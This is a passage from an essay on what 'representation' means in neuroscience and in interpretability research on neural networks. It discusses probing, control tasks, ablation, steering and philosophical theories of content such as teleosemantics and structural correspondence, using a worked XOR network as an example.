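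The heart example is an effective objection to the view that correlation is enough. It is a weaker objection to the MT result, where researchers changed the activity and the judgement changed with it. Brette complains that neuroscience in general makes causal claims that are too simple for a system of coupled parts, and he could say the same of "this activity causes that choice", but a simplified causal claim can still be true. He thinks that representation belongs to processes in the whole organism and that encodings can't supply it, so someone can accept his criticism of codes and still believe that animals represent their surroundings.

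### What researchers mean by the word

Luis Favela and Edouard Machery conducted the survey of philosophers and scientists mentioned in the previous section and reported it in *Investigating the concept of representation in the neural and psychological sciences* (2023). They sent 14,338 recruitment emails and also advertised on blogs, mailing lists and social media. In all, 736 people completed the survey, and the analysis covers 177 neuroscientists, 159 psychologists and 184 philosophers. Even if every participant had come from the emails, only about one in twenty of the people emailed would have completed the survey, so the sample may not be typical of these fields.

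Participants read descriptions of experiments in which part of a brain responds to pictures of faces, then rated six statements on a seven-point scale from "strongly agree" to "strongly disagree". Three statements implied that the activity stands for something (it represents the faces, is about them, or identifies them). Two were causal (it responds to the faces or processes them), and one was that it carries information about the faces. There were four sets of descriptions.

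| What the description varied or added | Result |
|---|---|
| One neuron responds, or a whole brain area does | Very little difference to the ratings |
| The area responds only to faces, or to houses as well | Psychologists were readier to say "represents" when the area responded only to faces; for neuroscientists the difference was not significant |
| The area's response merely correlates with faces, or also feeds a larger network | No detectable effect on "represents" |
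| An area that responds to faces responds once to a house | Neuroscientists and psychologists were unwilling to call this a misrepresentation |

When asked directly whether cognition involves representations, the overwhelming majority in each group said yes. Yet on average the neuroscientists and psychologists accepted that the activity responded to the faces, processed them and carried information about them, but neither agreed nor disagreed that it represented them. Their answers clustered around the middle rather than splitting into two opposed camps. Favela and Machery conclude that the concept is probably too imprecise and that scientists should either reform it or do without it, but they don't say which they prefer.

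The result on error is the most relevant to deep learning. Favela and Machery had predicted that scientists would be willing to speak of misrepresentation, but the scientists were not. Someone who calls a state a representation but won't say that it can be wrong is using the word much as engineers do. The vignette is weak evidence that neuroscientists use it this way, because they may regard one stray response as noise, and nothing in the description suggests that anyone mistook the house for a face.

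The neutral answers could also reflect caution about the evidence rather than not knowing what "representation" means. The descriptions reported recordings, and in one version a connection to a larger network, but never an intervention. A researcher who thinks that representation requires the kind of evidence collected in MT should withhold judgement about such cases.

In *Commentary on Favela and Machery*, Baker thinks the survey should have asked more about function. He suggests comparing activity in a small process found in one species with activity in a large, evolutionarily old one, to see whether scientists care about what a state evolved to do. He hopes to reserve "representation" for cases with evidence of more than a causal role.

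Richmond (2023), in a commentary with the same title as the survey paper, accepts that scientists can't sort brain activity neatly into representations and everything else, but denies that this makes the concept useless. People who study disinformation borrow models from virology without believing that a false rumour is a virus, and asking them whether it is one would reveal nothing about how the models help. *Experimental philosophy of science* (2026) builds on this and proposes having some scientists think about a system using one concept and some using another, and comparing how well they do on a research task. This is a good defence of the word, but if "represents" works as "virus" does in research on rumours, the usefulness of saying that a brain area represents faces is no evidence that it literally does.

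Elber-Dorozko and Gouvêa offer a different defence in *Ambiguity in the Concept of Representation*. They think the ambiguity is unavoidable for now because scientists have not agreed on what a successful explanation of perception or memory would look like. In their example, retinal cells respond to pressure as well as to light, which is why pressing on your eye makes you see flashes. Scientists say that the cells represent light because only the response to light helps explain vision. A reader commenting on their post asked how scientists will recognise success if the goal is still unspecified, which seems a fair question.

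Inês Hipólito, who wrote *Rejecting Cognitivism* with two others, draws the strongest conclusion from the survey. Hipólito's *Representation Crisis* takes the results as support for theories on which representing is a skill that people acquire through their culture, not something neurons do. The data don't support this conclusion, because most participants affirmed that cognition involves representations, and a neutral answer about one brain area doesn't show support for a rival theory.

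### An analogy, some methods and an inference

Deep learning borrowed several things from this research, each with different theoretical commitments. The oldest is an analogy between the layers of a network and the stages of vision. Fukushima's 1980 network, the neocognitron, alternated layers modelled on simple and complex cells. Modern convolutional networks keep the idea. Each unit in a convolutional layer takes input from a small patch of the image, and units at different positions share weights, so they respond to the same pattern wherever it appears. A pooling layer then combines the outputs of neighbouring units, so small shifts in the pattern's position affect the result less. In their 2015 review, LeCun and colleagues credit simple and complex cells as the direct inspiration for these layers.

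An engineer can use this design without believing anything about brains, because it would recognise dogs just as well if Hubel and Wiesel's wiring scheme turned out to be wrong. Deep learning does not owe much to theories of neural coding either. Santoro, Hill and colleagues (2019), in *Is coding a relevant metaphor for building AI?*, argue that coding is an insufficient guide for building systems that pursue goals in a changing environment. Brette quotes them as saying that the richest insights came from studying "control, optimization, and learning processes".

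Deep learning took methods from neuroscience too. Researchers measure a unit's tuning by showing the network many inputs and recording the unit's activation. They remove units, which they call ablation, much as neuroscientists study lesions. They also train probes to read a property off the activations, as neuroscientists decode a stimulus from spikes. None of this assumes that the network resembles a brain, but the methods have some of the same difficulties in both fields. Morcos and colleagues (2018) removed units from image-recognition networks and found that a unit's tuning, measured by how selectively it responded to one class of image, was a poor guide to how much its removal harmed the network's performance.

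The inference from similarities between a network's activations and brain activity to shared representations assumes that networks work as brains do in the relevant respects. The analogy and the methods do not depend on this assumption.

### Scoring networks against brains

To measure the resemblance, researchers show the same images to an animal and to a network. They then try to predict the response at each recording site n from the activations at one layer:

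r̂ₙ(s) = bₙ + Σₖ wₙₖ aₖ(s)

Here aₖ(s) is the activation of unit k for image s, and r̂ₙ(s) is the predicted response. The researchers fit the weights wₙₖ and the constant bₙ on some of the images and test the prediction on the rest. A brain cell responds a little differently each time it receives the same image, so they divide the share of the variation that the model predicts by the share that is repeatable. If the model predicts 30 per cent of a site's variation and 60 per cent is repeatable, the score is 50 per cent. Because the weights are fitted for the comparison and aren't part of the network, a good score means that some weighted mixture of units predicts the site's responses, not that any single unit behaves like a brain cell.

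The leading early result is from Yamins, Hong and colleagues (2014), who recorded from 168 sites in the inferior temporal cortex of macaques, a late stage of object vision. The top layer of their network explained about 48.5 per cent of the repeatable variation in these recordings, far more than earlier models had. They had optimised the network to categorise objects, not to match the recordings. Across many networks, those that categorised objects better also tended to predict the brain's responses better. This makes it plausible that the task pushes brains and networks towards similar solutions.

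Bowers and colleagues gave the main criticism in *Deep Problems with Neural Network Models of Human Vision* (2023). Photographs differ in many ways at once, so a network can predict a brain's responses while relying on different properties. If the brain relies on shape and the network on texture, the network's texture units will still predict the brain's shape responses as long as cat shapes come with cat fur in the test images. Geirhos and colleagues (2019) found this difference between people and standard networks using pictures with the outline of a cat and the skin of an elephant. People mostly said "cat", while the networks mostly said "elephant". Bowers and colleagues want experiments that vary one property at a time. In a published reply, DiCarlo, Yamins and colleagues defended shared benchmarks, which any model able to process images can take and to which critics can add harder tests.

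By 2025 the debate had shifted to what the scores can be expected to show. Gokce and Schrimpf (2025) trained more than 600 vision networks and found that larger ones kept getting closer to human behaviour while their match to neural recordings levelled off. Feather and colleagues (2025) proposed a stricter standard, that a network should match a brain as closely as one individual's brain matches another's. Feghhi and colleagues (2024) showed that some of the high scores for language models came from how researchers split the data. When neighbouring moments of a recording are divided between the fitting and test sets, a trivial measure of closeness in time can outperform the language model. Members of the same group took this argument further in a 2025 paper with "illusions of alignment" in its title. The correction by Gröger and colleagues showed that similarity scores between models can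 also mislead.

Networks and brains may still have something in common. The 2014 result was an advance in prediction, and texture can't explain all of it. But the score is weak evidence for a shared representation, because it doesn't show which property of the images produced the match.

### Whether complete access solves the problem

Researchers can read and change every activation in a network, so they can repeat a trial exactly and alter one unit while leaving its neighbours alone. Salzman and colleagues could do none of these things, so claims about networks could in principle rest on much better evidence than claims about brains.

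This makes some of Brette's worries tractable. If a unit's activation depends on brightness as well as slant, researchers can map both dependencies and then trace whether and how the next layer separates them. The heart problem also has a practical answer, which is to change the unit and see whether anything that depends on slant changes too.

Being able to record and remove every part of a system doesn't guarantee understanding it, however. Jonas and Kording (2017) had this access to the transistors of a simulated microprocessor running old video games, including Donkey Kong, and applied the standard methods of neuroscience to it. They found transistors whose removal stopped one game but not the others, and transistors that seemed tuned to the brightness of the screen. Engineers already knew how the chip works, and neither finding describes it, since no transistor is dedicated to running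 Donkey Kong. Ablation in a network can mislead in the same way, because the later layers receive combinations of activations that did not occur in training.

Even with full access to a network, researchers can't tell whether a unit represents an edge in the image or the boundary of an object if the two always occur together in the data. They can make images that separate the two, as Geirhos and colleagues did with shape and texture, but they first have to think of the alternative interpretation.

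How much a claim about a network relies on neuroscience therefore depends on the evidence for it. The argument that a layer represents objects because it predicts the responses of cells in the inferior temporal cortex needs a prior account of what those cells represent, so any doubt about that account is also a doubt about the argument. An argument based on interventions on the network doesn't need such an account. In Hinton's family-tree network, for example, one could set unit 2 to the value it has for Colin's parents, leave everything else as it is for Colin, and check whether the network's answers move up a generation.

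## Information, usable format and actual use

If that test on the family-tree network succeeded, it would show that the network uses unit 2. Seeing that the unit's activation varies with generation, or training a probe to read the generation off it, would show less. Researchers speak of representations when they report any of these results. In *Use and usability*, Baker, Lange, Richmond and colleagues sort the different usages into three levels:

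- Information (Level 1): a state represents whatever it carries information about, which means that the two are statistically related and not by coincidence.
- Usability (Level 2): a state represents something if its information is relevant to the system's goals and has a format that a later stage could use.
- Use (Level 3): a state represents something if it actually affects what the system does, in a way that fits what it is supposed to represent.

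Information can be relevant to a task without being in a usable format, or the reverse. The signals leaving the retina contain information about which object is in view, but only a complicated decoder could extract it. A rat's brain might encode the texture of a maze's walls in an easily readable form, even though the texture doesn't help the rat get through the maze. The texture would matter if the rat were looking for a place to climb out, so relevance depends on how the researcher describes the task.

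Baker and his co-authors do not rank the levels or treat each as a stricter version of the one before. For example, place cells can be active for a route that a mouse is only imagining. This activity may help with planning, although it carries no information about where the mouse is now. Someone who has memorised a foreign phrase by its sound has a stored state that does not yet help them understand anything. A researcher who counted only states in actual use would overlook the part this state plays in learning the language later.

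At a 2024 conference, the group asked visitors to its poster which level they think at and which they publish at. Some said they think about use but publish claims about usability, or think about usability but publish claims about information. Nobody reported the reverse. The poll was small and informal, but it fits the idea that claims about use are harder to support. Even if no level is better than another, evidence for a claim at one level may not support a claim at another.

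### The levels in a small network

A network that computes "exclusive or" (XOR) shows the difference. It has two inputs, each 0 or 1, and outputs 1 when exactly one of them is 1. One hidden unit computes OR, so it is 1 when at least one input is 1. Another computes AND, so it is 1 only when both inputs are 1. The output is OR minus AND. A third hidden unit copies the first input, but its outgoing weight is zero, so it has no effect on the output.

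| Inputs | OR | AND | Copy of first input | Output (OR − AND) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0, 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 1, 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1, 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

At the information level, the standard measure is mutual information, I(Z; A) = H(Z) − H(Z | A). This is the uncertainty about a property Z minus the uncertainty that remains once the state A is known. If the four rows are equally likely, the uncertainty about XOR is 1 bit, as for a fair coin. Knowing both inputs removes all of it, so together they carry 1 bit of information about XOR. Either input alone carries no information about XOR, because the other is still equally likely to be on or off. The OR and AND units together carry 1 bit, and each alone carries about 0.31 bits.

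By this measure, the hidden layer adds no information. Under the data-processing inequality, if a network computes A from the input X alone, then I(Z; A) can't be greater than I(Z; X). The OR and AND units even lose some information about the inputs, since their activations are the same whichever single input is on. Likewise, no layer of an image network can contain more information about the dog in a photograph than the pixels do.

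The hidden layer changes the format of the information. Reading XOR linearly from the inputs would require weights w₁ and w₂ and a constant b that make w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + b positive when exactly one input is on and negative otherwise. The two cases with one input on require w₁ + b > 0 and w₂ + b > 0, which add up to w₁ + w₂ + 2b > 0. The other two cases require b < 0 and w₁ + w₂ + b < 0, which add up to w₁ + w₂ + 2b < 0. No numbers can satisfy both. XOR can be read linearly from the hidden layer by subtracting AND from OR.

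One can also measure this gain in bits, as the amount of uncertainty a particular family of probes can remove. *Conditional probing* (2021) applies this measure, called usable information, to language models. For a linear probe that outputs probabilities, the inputs to the XOR network contain no usable information about XOR, because the best the probe can do is assign a probability of one half to every row. The hidden layer contains 1 bit. Usable information can therefore increase from layer to layer, although mutual information can't, which offers an explanation at the usability level of what a network's layers are for.

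*What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn a "World Model"?* (Li, Viégas and Wattenberg, 2025) makes this a condition on what counts as learned. Something that a simple probe can read from a hidden layer counts only if an equally simple function of the input would not give the same result. With linear probes, XOR meets this condition, but the copy of the first input does not, because a linear probe could already read it from the input.

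The copy unit still meets the requirements of the usability level. It carries a full bit about the first input, a linear probe can read it perfectly, and the first input matters for the task. But changing this unit cannot affect the output, so it represents nothing at the level of use. Li and colleagues describe the same possibility for large networks, where readable information may be in one part of a layer while later layers respond only to another part.

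### When a state can be wrong

Suppose the second input is on, the first is off, and a fault keeps the OR unit off, so the network answers 0 instead of 1. The information level gives no basis for saying that the hidden layer misrepresented the inputs, although that is a natural description. Frequent faults would lower the mutual information, but no single state would count as an error. A unit that was on exactly when XOR was 0 would carry a full bit about XOR, the same as a unit that was on exactly when XOR was 1. *Use and usability* gives the example of someone wearing prism glasses who reaches to the wrong side of a cup, even though their visual system contains as much information about the cup's location as anyone else's.

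The usability level allows for errors once the researcher specifies a task. People sometimes see faces in electrical outlets. Suppose an area of the brain responds to outlets exactly as it does to faces. At the information level, it represents "a face or an outlet" and is right both times. If its task is to find other people, however, its response to the outlet is a mistake. This explanation depends on the researcher's choice of task, and nothing at the usability level can settle a disagreement about which task is right. Classifying a response as a mistake also doesn't show whether it had any consequences. If a fault switched off the copy unit while the first input was on, a researcher could call that an error even though the network still gave the right answer.

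Of the faults in the OR unit and the copy unit, only the first explains the wrong answer at the level of use. A wrong state also differs from a correct state that is misused. If the weight from AND to the output were +1 instead of −1, the hidden layer would be correct when both inputs were on, but the output would be 2. Baker and his co-authors suggest that the prism wearer's reaching may be a case of misuse, since the information about the cup is present but leads to the wrong movement.

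A causal effect alone is not enough, though. A stroke could change whether a frog snaps at a fly without being about flies. The effect has to be the one we would expect given the proposed content, and what determines that content is a separate question. Use also doesn't require an inner observer who looks at the representations. The "user" in *Use and usability* can be whatever process draws on the state to perform the task, such as the output unit of the XOR network.

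### Reading a property from activations

Mutual information is easy to calculate for four rows but hard to measure directly in a large network, so researchers usually train a probe instead. Harding (2023), in *Operationalising Representation in Natural Language Processing*, explains how a probe's loss, a measure of how bad its predictions are, sets a minimum for the information in the activations. If the property has 1 bit of uncertainty and the probe's average loss on new examples is 0.2 bits, the activations carry at least 0.8 bits about it. A linear probe's success also shows that the format is simple, but a linear probe can fail even when the information is present, as it does with the XOR inputs.

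Representational similarity analysis, another method at the usability level, compares whole layers by checking which pairs of inputs have similar activations, much as Huh and colleagues compared models. In the XOR network, the two rows with one input on have identical OR and AND activations, but adding the idle copy unit makes their activations differ. Two networks that compute XOR in the same way can therefore have different similarity structures. A test closer to actual use is to feed one network's activations into the later layers of another and measure how well the combination performs.

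Another problem with probes is that they are also trained. Given the raw XOR inputs, a probe with two hidden units of its own could learn OR and AND and score perfectly. Its success would come from its own training and would not show what the network had computed.

Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, devised a test for this. They used ELMo, a 2018 language model whose vector for a word depends on the surrounding sentence, and trained probes to predict each word's part of speech from 45 categories. They made a control task by assigning each distinct word a random category that stayed the same wherever the word occurred. These categories are unrelated to grammar, so a probe can predict them only by recognising each word and memorising its category. They defined a probe's selectivity as its accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control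 task.

| Probe on ELMo's first layer | Part of speech (%) | Random labels (%) | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 |
| One hidden layer of 1,000 units | 97.3 | 92.8 | 4.5 |
| One hidden layer of 10 units | 97.2 | 80.6 | 16.6 |

The three probes score almost the same on the real task, but the large one does nearly as well on the random version. On a second task, finding the word that each word depends on grammatically, a probe with one large hidden layer did slightly better on the random version (93.0 per cent) than on the real one (92.3). Dropout, which randomly switches off some of a probe's units during training, is a popular way to restrain probes, but it did not reliably help.

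Control tasks also changed the comparison between ELMo's layers. A linear probe predicts part of speech slightly more accurately from the first layer than from the second (97.2 per cent against 96.6), but its selectivity is higher on the second (31.4 against 26.0). Hewitt and Liang suggest that words are easier to identify from the first layer, which would help a probe to memorise them. From accuracy alone, a researcher might have concluded that the first layer represents grammar better.

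Later researchers accepted the need for a baseline but criticised this one. Pimentel and colleagues, in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020), pointed out that "love" can be a noun or a verb in English but has only one label in the control task. The best strategy for the control task is to memorise each word's label and guess the most common label for new words, so the task differs from the real one in more than its lack of grammar. In *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length* (2020), Voita and Titov proposed measuring how compactly the labels can be transmitted to someone who already has the activations. This measure reflects both the probe's final accuracy and the effort needed to reach it. They tested it on Hewitt and Liang's data with a probe known for low selectivity, and argued that, unlike selectivity, it doesn't require careful tuning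 of the probe.

*Probing via Prompting* (2022) questions the assumption that only the probe can be responsible for success on random labels. The researchers prompted the language model itself for parts of speech, and the same method reached 74.48 per cent on random labels. It was the worst of the probes they compared by selectivity, but their other tests suggested that it was the best. They concluded that the model's own representations may contribute to success even when the labels are random.

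The XOR network has a similar problem. With the copy unit included, the activations for the four rows don't all lie in one plane, so a linear probe can fit any labels, even random ones. The selectivity for XOR would therefore be zero, although the hidden layer computes it. Low selectivity is a reason not to rely on a probe's accuracy, but it isn't evidence that the network lacks the property. A recent survey, *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), still presents control tasks as a baseline and takes high selectivity to indicate that the representation "genuinely encodes the target property". High selectivity may indicate encoding, but it doesn't show that anything later in the network uses what is encoded.

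### Changing activations

Researchers test whether a network uses information by intervening on its activations, for example by ablating a unit (setting its activation to zero). In the XOR network, ablating the copy unit doesn't change the output. Ablating the AND unit makes the network output 1 when both inputs are on, and ablating the OR unit prevents it from ever outputting 1. Researchers also use patching, in which they run the network on one input and insert an activation recorded from another. When both inputs are off, inserting the OR activation recorded with only one input on changes the output from 0 to 1.

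In steering, researchers push an activation towards a chosen value to control the output. Li and colleagues describe a well-known 2017 case in which Radford and colleagues trained a network to predict the next character of Amazon reviews. The activation of a single unit predicted very well whether a review was favourable. Fixing this unit at zero made the network generate negative reviews, and fixing it at one made it generate positive ones. The unit affected the tone of the text but did not determine which character came next.

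Harding combines probes and interventions in three criteria for saying that a language model's activations represent a property of its input. The activations must carry information about the property (Information), the model must use that information to perform a task (Use), and the activations must be able, at least in principle, to misrepresent the property (Misrepresentation). Harding doesn't offer these as strictly necessary and sufficient conditions, because philosophers will fill in the details differently.

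Researchers can test for Information by checking whether a probe for the property succeeds on new examples. To test for Use, they can intervene on the model so that every plausible probe for the property becomes less certain, while leaving other properties alone, and check whether the output gets worse in the expected way. Suppose a model continuing "the man with the children" gives "is" a much higher probability than "are". If an intervention removes the information about whether the subject is singular or plural, the two words should become about equally likely. If the model instead gives "was" a high probability, the intervention probably changed something else.

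To test for Misrepresentation, the experimenter starts with a mistake the model makes. Harding imagines that the language model BERT wrongly classifies "John danced waltzes across the room" as ungrammatical, perhaps because it represents "waltzes" as a verb. The experimenter adjusts the activations until probes identify the word as a noun. If BERT then rates the sentence as more acceptable, that supports the explanation that it had represented the word as a verb.

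The OR and AND units of the XOR network satisfy all three criteria. A linear probe can read XOR from them. To test Use, one can set the difference between the two activations to 0.5 without changing their sum. The output is then 0.5 on every row, halfway between the two answers, as expected if the information about XOR is gone. In the case where a fault kept the OR unit off, switching it back on corrects the answer. The copy unit satisfies only Information. Even when a fault makes it disagree with the first input, correcting the unit never improves the output, so by Harding's test it misrepresents nothing.

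The result in this example also depends on the choice of probes. The sum of OR and AND is the number of inputs that are on, so a nonlinear probe could still recover XOR after the intervention. Only linear probes matter here, because the output unit is linear. Large networks usually have many nonlinear layers after the one under study, and Harding treats which probes are plausible there as an open problem. The raw inputs are a harder case because the rest of the XOR network can extract XOR from them, so a broad enough range of probes would imply that the inputs already represent it. By the same reasoning, a person's retina would represent objects because the rest of their brain can decode them.

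*Representation in large language models* (2025) objects that tying representation to a particular task makes explanations less general, and denies that a misrepresentation criterion is needed. *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* (2024), which is about identifying beliefs, also calls that criterion redundant for its purposes. This objection to the criterion is reasonable if the criteria are used only to decide which states count as representations. In the XOR network, any state that passes the test for Use could also cause a wrong answer if it took the wrong value, so requiring the possibility of error rules out no further states. Harding's test for misrepresentation is still useful for explaining particular mistakes.

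### When interventions mislead

A common experiment is to train a probe to read a property from a network's activations, delete the direction the probe reads (a weighted combination of units), and measure how much worse the network performs. Researchers often take a large drop to mean the network needs the property, and no drop to mean it doesn't. Jiang (2026) argues in *Refit the Probe* that neither conclusion follows, because the property usually survives the deletion. Suppose a layer contains a value y twice, as h = (y, y), and the probe reads the first copy. Deleting that copy leaves (0, y). The old probe fails, but a new one can read y from the second copy. If later layers use the first copy, performance collapses, and if they use the second, performance doesn't change. The layer still contains y in both cases, so neither result shows how the network would perform without it.

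Jiang tested this on small networks of several designs. One task was parity, an extension of XOR to longer strings in which the network reports whether the number of 1s so far is odd. After one direction was deleted, a newly trained probe came within 0.02 of the original accuracy in 58 of 60 cases. When the task was to track how deeply brackets were nested, deleting one direction could lower the network's accuracy by nearly a third. Even then, a new probe did as well as before, so a large drop in accuracy doesn't show that the information is gone.

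To remove more of the information, Jiang used iterative null space projection, an existing method that deletes a probe's direction, trains a new probe on what remains, and repeats until linear probes do no better than chance or the number of deletions reaches a limit. On parity and a task about reordering three objects, deleting one direction had lowered accuracy by at most 4.9 per cent. Deleting the whole set removed between 78 and 98 per cent of the accuracy above chance in nine of the ten combinations of task and design, while deleting the same number of random directions removed less than 4 per cent. Most of the states that had seemed unused were therefore important for the task.

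These results come from a single preprint and varied considerably between training runs. The deletion was often incomplete, especially in the larger pretrained models, where it reduced probes to chance accuracy in only 4 of 16 cases. It also removes only information that linear probes can detect. One small network still solved parity after linear probes could no longer detect it in the layer. But the check Jiang recommends, training a new probe after the deletion, takes little compute and would reveal many failed ablations.

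Successfully steering a network by changing an internal state doesn't prove that the network ordinarily uses that state to produce the output. Jiang cites Makelov and colleagues (2024), who showed that changing a set of directions can alter the output as if a property had changed, even though the effect travels through a normally dormant pathway. In related work on editing facts in language models, Hase and colleagues (2023) found that the layer where a causal experiment locates a fact is not a reliable guide to the best layer to edit.

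Williams and colleagues (2025) report Harding's argument that iterative null space projection can't separate the content a researcher has in mind from a confounding one, even when the deletion is complete. Comparison with random directions shows that the damage isn't what any large deletion would cause, but it doesn't rule out a second property that varies with the first. Jiang's bracket task is an extreme case because the depth of nesting always equals the number of opening brackets minus the number of closing brackets so far, which Jiang confirmed at all 17,844 positions checked. Any deletion that removes one quantity removes the other, so it can't show whether the network was representing depth or just keeping a tally.

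## What makes an internal state about one thing rather than another

In Jiang's bracket task, the depth of nesting and a running tally always had the same value, so no deletion could show which of the two the network represented. To answer that kind of question, we need a theory of content, which explains what makes a state about one thing rather than something else that always accompanies it. Philosophers developed such theories for animals and people, and much of the debate concerns a problem Jerry Fodor described in 1987.

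### The disjunction problem

The simplest theory of content is causal. Dogs cause a certain state in the brain, so that state represents dogs. Landau and Keren use Fodor's objection to this theory in their discussion of machine learning. Step by step, it goes like this:

1. A state represents whatever causes it.
2. Dogs cause a particular state, the "dog" state.
3. A horse in poor light sometimes causes the same state.
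4. The state therefore represents dogs-or-horses-in-poor-light.
5. When the horse causes the state, something that it represents is present, so the state is correct.
6. The same is true of anything else that causes the state, so it can never be wrong.

A state that can't be wrong is not a representation in the philosophical sense. Steps 2 and 3 are ordinary facts about animals and eyesight, so we have to reject step 1.

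Counting only what causes the state in good conditions doesn't save the first step, because good conditions for spotting dogs are those in which only dogs cause the state, and we can't pick these out unless we already know that the state is about dogs. The causal theory also gives no reason to say that the state is about the dog rather than the light it reflects or the image on the retina, since all three are stages in the causal chain that produces the state.

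The same problem arises for networks. Suppose engineers train a network to name the animal in a photograph. Every cow in the training set stands on grass, and no other animal does. After training, one unit just before the output is strongly active for every cow photograph and almost inactive for the rest. When the engineers test new pictures, the unit stays inactive for a cow on a beach but activates for an empty meadow. On the causal theory, the unit represents cows-on-grass-or-empty-meadows, so its response to the meadow was correct.

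The new pictures separate cows from grass and show that the unit responds to grass, but they don't show what it represents. It may represent grass, in which case its response to the meadow was correct. Or it may represent cows, but badly, because it relies on grass to detect them. Both descriptions fit the unit's activation for every possible picture and differ only on whether its response to the meadow was a mistake. Tests for information, usable format and actual use don't settle this, because they start from a proposal about what the unit represents.

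### Function and history

Teleosemantics, developed by Ruth Millikan and Fred Dretske in the 1980s, ties content to function. A heart pumps blood and also makes a noise, but its function is to pump, because pumping kept animals with hearts alive. In its classical versions, the theory holds that a state represents whatever it has the function of indicating, and that it gets this function from a history in which indicating that thing was useful. If the "dog" state survived because it helped animals deal with dogs, then it is in error when a horse sets it off.

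The theory allows a detector to respond to one property while representing another. Williams (2025), in *Can structural correspondences ground real world representational content in Large Language Models?*, illustrates this with an example from the philosopher Nicholas Shea. Frogs snap at small dark flying things, and the habit has persisted because those things were usually flies, or at least food. A frog that catches something inedible has therefore failed, even though it responded as frogs always do. The example doesn't settle whether the detector represents flies or food, since catching one usually meant catching the other.

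Teleosemantics supports the view that the cow unit represents cows. Training strengthened whatever made the network's answers match the labels, and the labels came from people who were looking for cows. If the training set had included an empty meadow, its label would not have been "cow" and training would have weakened the unit's response to it, so on this account the response to the new meadow is an error.

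This verdict depends on the unit's place in the network and on the kind of training. Suppose the unit is in an earlier layer, and later layers combine its activation with those of units that respond to horns and hides. Its function might then be to indicate grass, which the later layers use as a sign of cows. In that case the unit correctly indicated grass in the meadow, and the error occurred in the later layers. Landau and Keren accordingly stress that content depends on the parts of a system that use a state as well as on what produces it. If the engineers had trained the network without labels, by making it fill in missing patches of photographs, nothing in its history would favour cows over grass as what the unit represents.

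The best-known objection to teleosemantics is Donald Davidson's Swampman (1987). Lightning strikes a swamp and by chance assembles a molecule-for-molecule duplicate of a human being. Swampman has no evolutionary history, and none of his states has ever been useful for anything, so on classical teleosemantics they represent nothing. This is hard to believe, because he behaves just like the original and seems to talk about things such as the weather.

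In a network version, a random number generator happens to produce exactly the weights of the trained cow network. (A copied file is different, because its weights result from the original's training.) The accidental twin would give the same answer to every photograph and the same result under every probe, ablation and patch. A philosopher who ties content to history must say that the trained network can be wrong about the meadow and that its twin can't. On that view, experiments on weights and activations can't establish content on their own, because content also depends on how the network was trained. This is less troubling for networks than for people, because accidental twins don't occur in practice and engineers can keep records of training.

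Shea's theory, from his 2018 book *Representation in Cognitive Science*, requires a much shorter history. According to Landau and Keren, Shea accepts that Swampman's states have no settled content at first, but holds that they acquire it as Swampman acts on his surroundings, learns from the results and keeps the habits that work. Williams lists three processes that can provide the right history on this view: natural selection, a contribution to the system's own survival, and learning from feedback. In each case a disposition persists because of what it achieved in the past. That gives us a reason to call some outcomes successes and others accidents, and the reason doesn't depend on an observer's interests.

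Training a network looks like a clear case of learning from feedback. The network keeps its function even if its weights stay fixed afterwards, because the function comes from its past training. The cow network therefore qualifies. Its accidental twin would qualify only after further training, or perhaps through the second process, if a farmer kept it running because it was good at finding cows. It is harder to say which function training gives a network, because people can describe the same feedback in more than one way.

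### Mirroring the relations among things

Another family of theories starts with relations between states. On a map, the distances between marks match the distances between towns, and this seems to be part of why the map represents those towns. A structural correspondence pairs internal states with outside things so that relations among the states preserve the pattern of relations among the things. The two relations can be of different kinds. In a rat's hippocampus, place cells for neighbouring locations tend to be strongly connected, so connection strength corresponds to nearness in space. In some models of route planning, the rat's brain uses these connections to find a short path while the rat is standing still.

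Correspondences are too common to give a state content by themselves. The activations 0.2, 0.5 and 0.9 match the order of any three things that can be ordered, such as three siblings by age or three cities from south to north. Larger structures rule out more pairings, but they can still match two things at once. Suppose that one layer of the animal network gives similar activations to cows and horses and very different ones to fish. This could mirror how alike the animals are, but if the cows and horses in the photographs stand on straw and the fish are under water, it could also mirror how alike the backgrounds are.

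Advocates of this approach therefore require the system to exploit the correspondence. Williams, drawing on Shea, divides this requirement into two conditions. The first, causal sensitivity, is that later processing must respond to the relation among the internal states. Small differences in colour between neurons might match something in the environment, but they would fail this condition because nothing in the brain responds to the colour of neurons. The second, success relevance, is that the system's success at its tasks must depend on how closely the internal structure matches the external one. Distances between patterns of activity in a frog's brain might by chance match distances between asteroids in another galaxy. Even if the frog's brain were sensitive to the distances between patterns, their match with the asteroids would not affect whether the frog caught flies.

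We can't apply the second condition to the animal network until we specify its task. On photographs like those in the training set, matching the backgrounds works as well as matching the animals, so either match is enough if the task is to reproduce the labels in this collection. But if the task is to name animals wherever they are, only the match with animals is reliable. Williams appeals to the system's history to decide between such tasks, so on this version of the theory, structural correspondence still needs something very like teleosemantics.

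### Are a language model's states about the world or about text?

The internal states of a language model trained only on text might represent Poland and Warsaw, or only how people use the words "Poland" and "Warsaw". The same question arises for everything the model outputs.

Emily Bender and Alexander Koller (2020) argued for the second view with a thought experiment. Two English speakers on separate desert islands talk by underwater telegraph. A clever octopus listens in and learns which signals tend to follow which, then breaks the cable and begins to answer one of the speakers. It may reply sensibly to a message about coconuts, but it has never dealt with a coconut and has no way to connect the signal to one. Bender and Koller were asking whether models understand language, and Williams applies the argument to internal states. One reply is that the model's states are related to coconuts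 indirectly, since they vary with the word, and the word varies with the presence of coconuts. Williams sees a serious problem with this reply, because people often mention coconuts when there are none around.

Structural correspondence is more promising. In 2021, Abdou and colleagues found that the similarities between language models' activations for different colour terms matched the similarities between the colours as people see them, to a modest but statistically significant degree. But the way people write about colours has a similar structure, so a model that mirrored only the use of colour words would also mirror the colours as a side effect.

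There is also some evidence of causal sensitivity. Merullo and colleagues (2024) studied how language models answer questions about capital cities and found that certain layers add a vector to the activations that changes the answer from "Poland" to "Warsaw". When they added the same vector while the model was processing other countries, it often had a similar effect, changing "China" to "Beijing". In 37 per cent of cases it had no effect, and often it made the right city more likely without making it the answer. The experiment suggests that some models use a consistent relation between their states for countries and for capitals. It doesn't show whether the models succeed because this relation matches the political facts or because it matches how people write.

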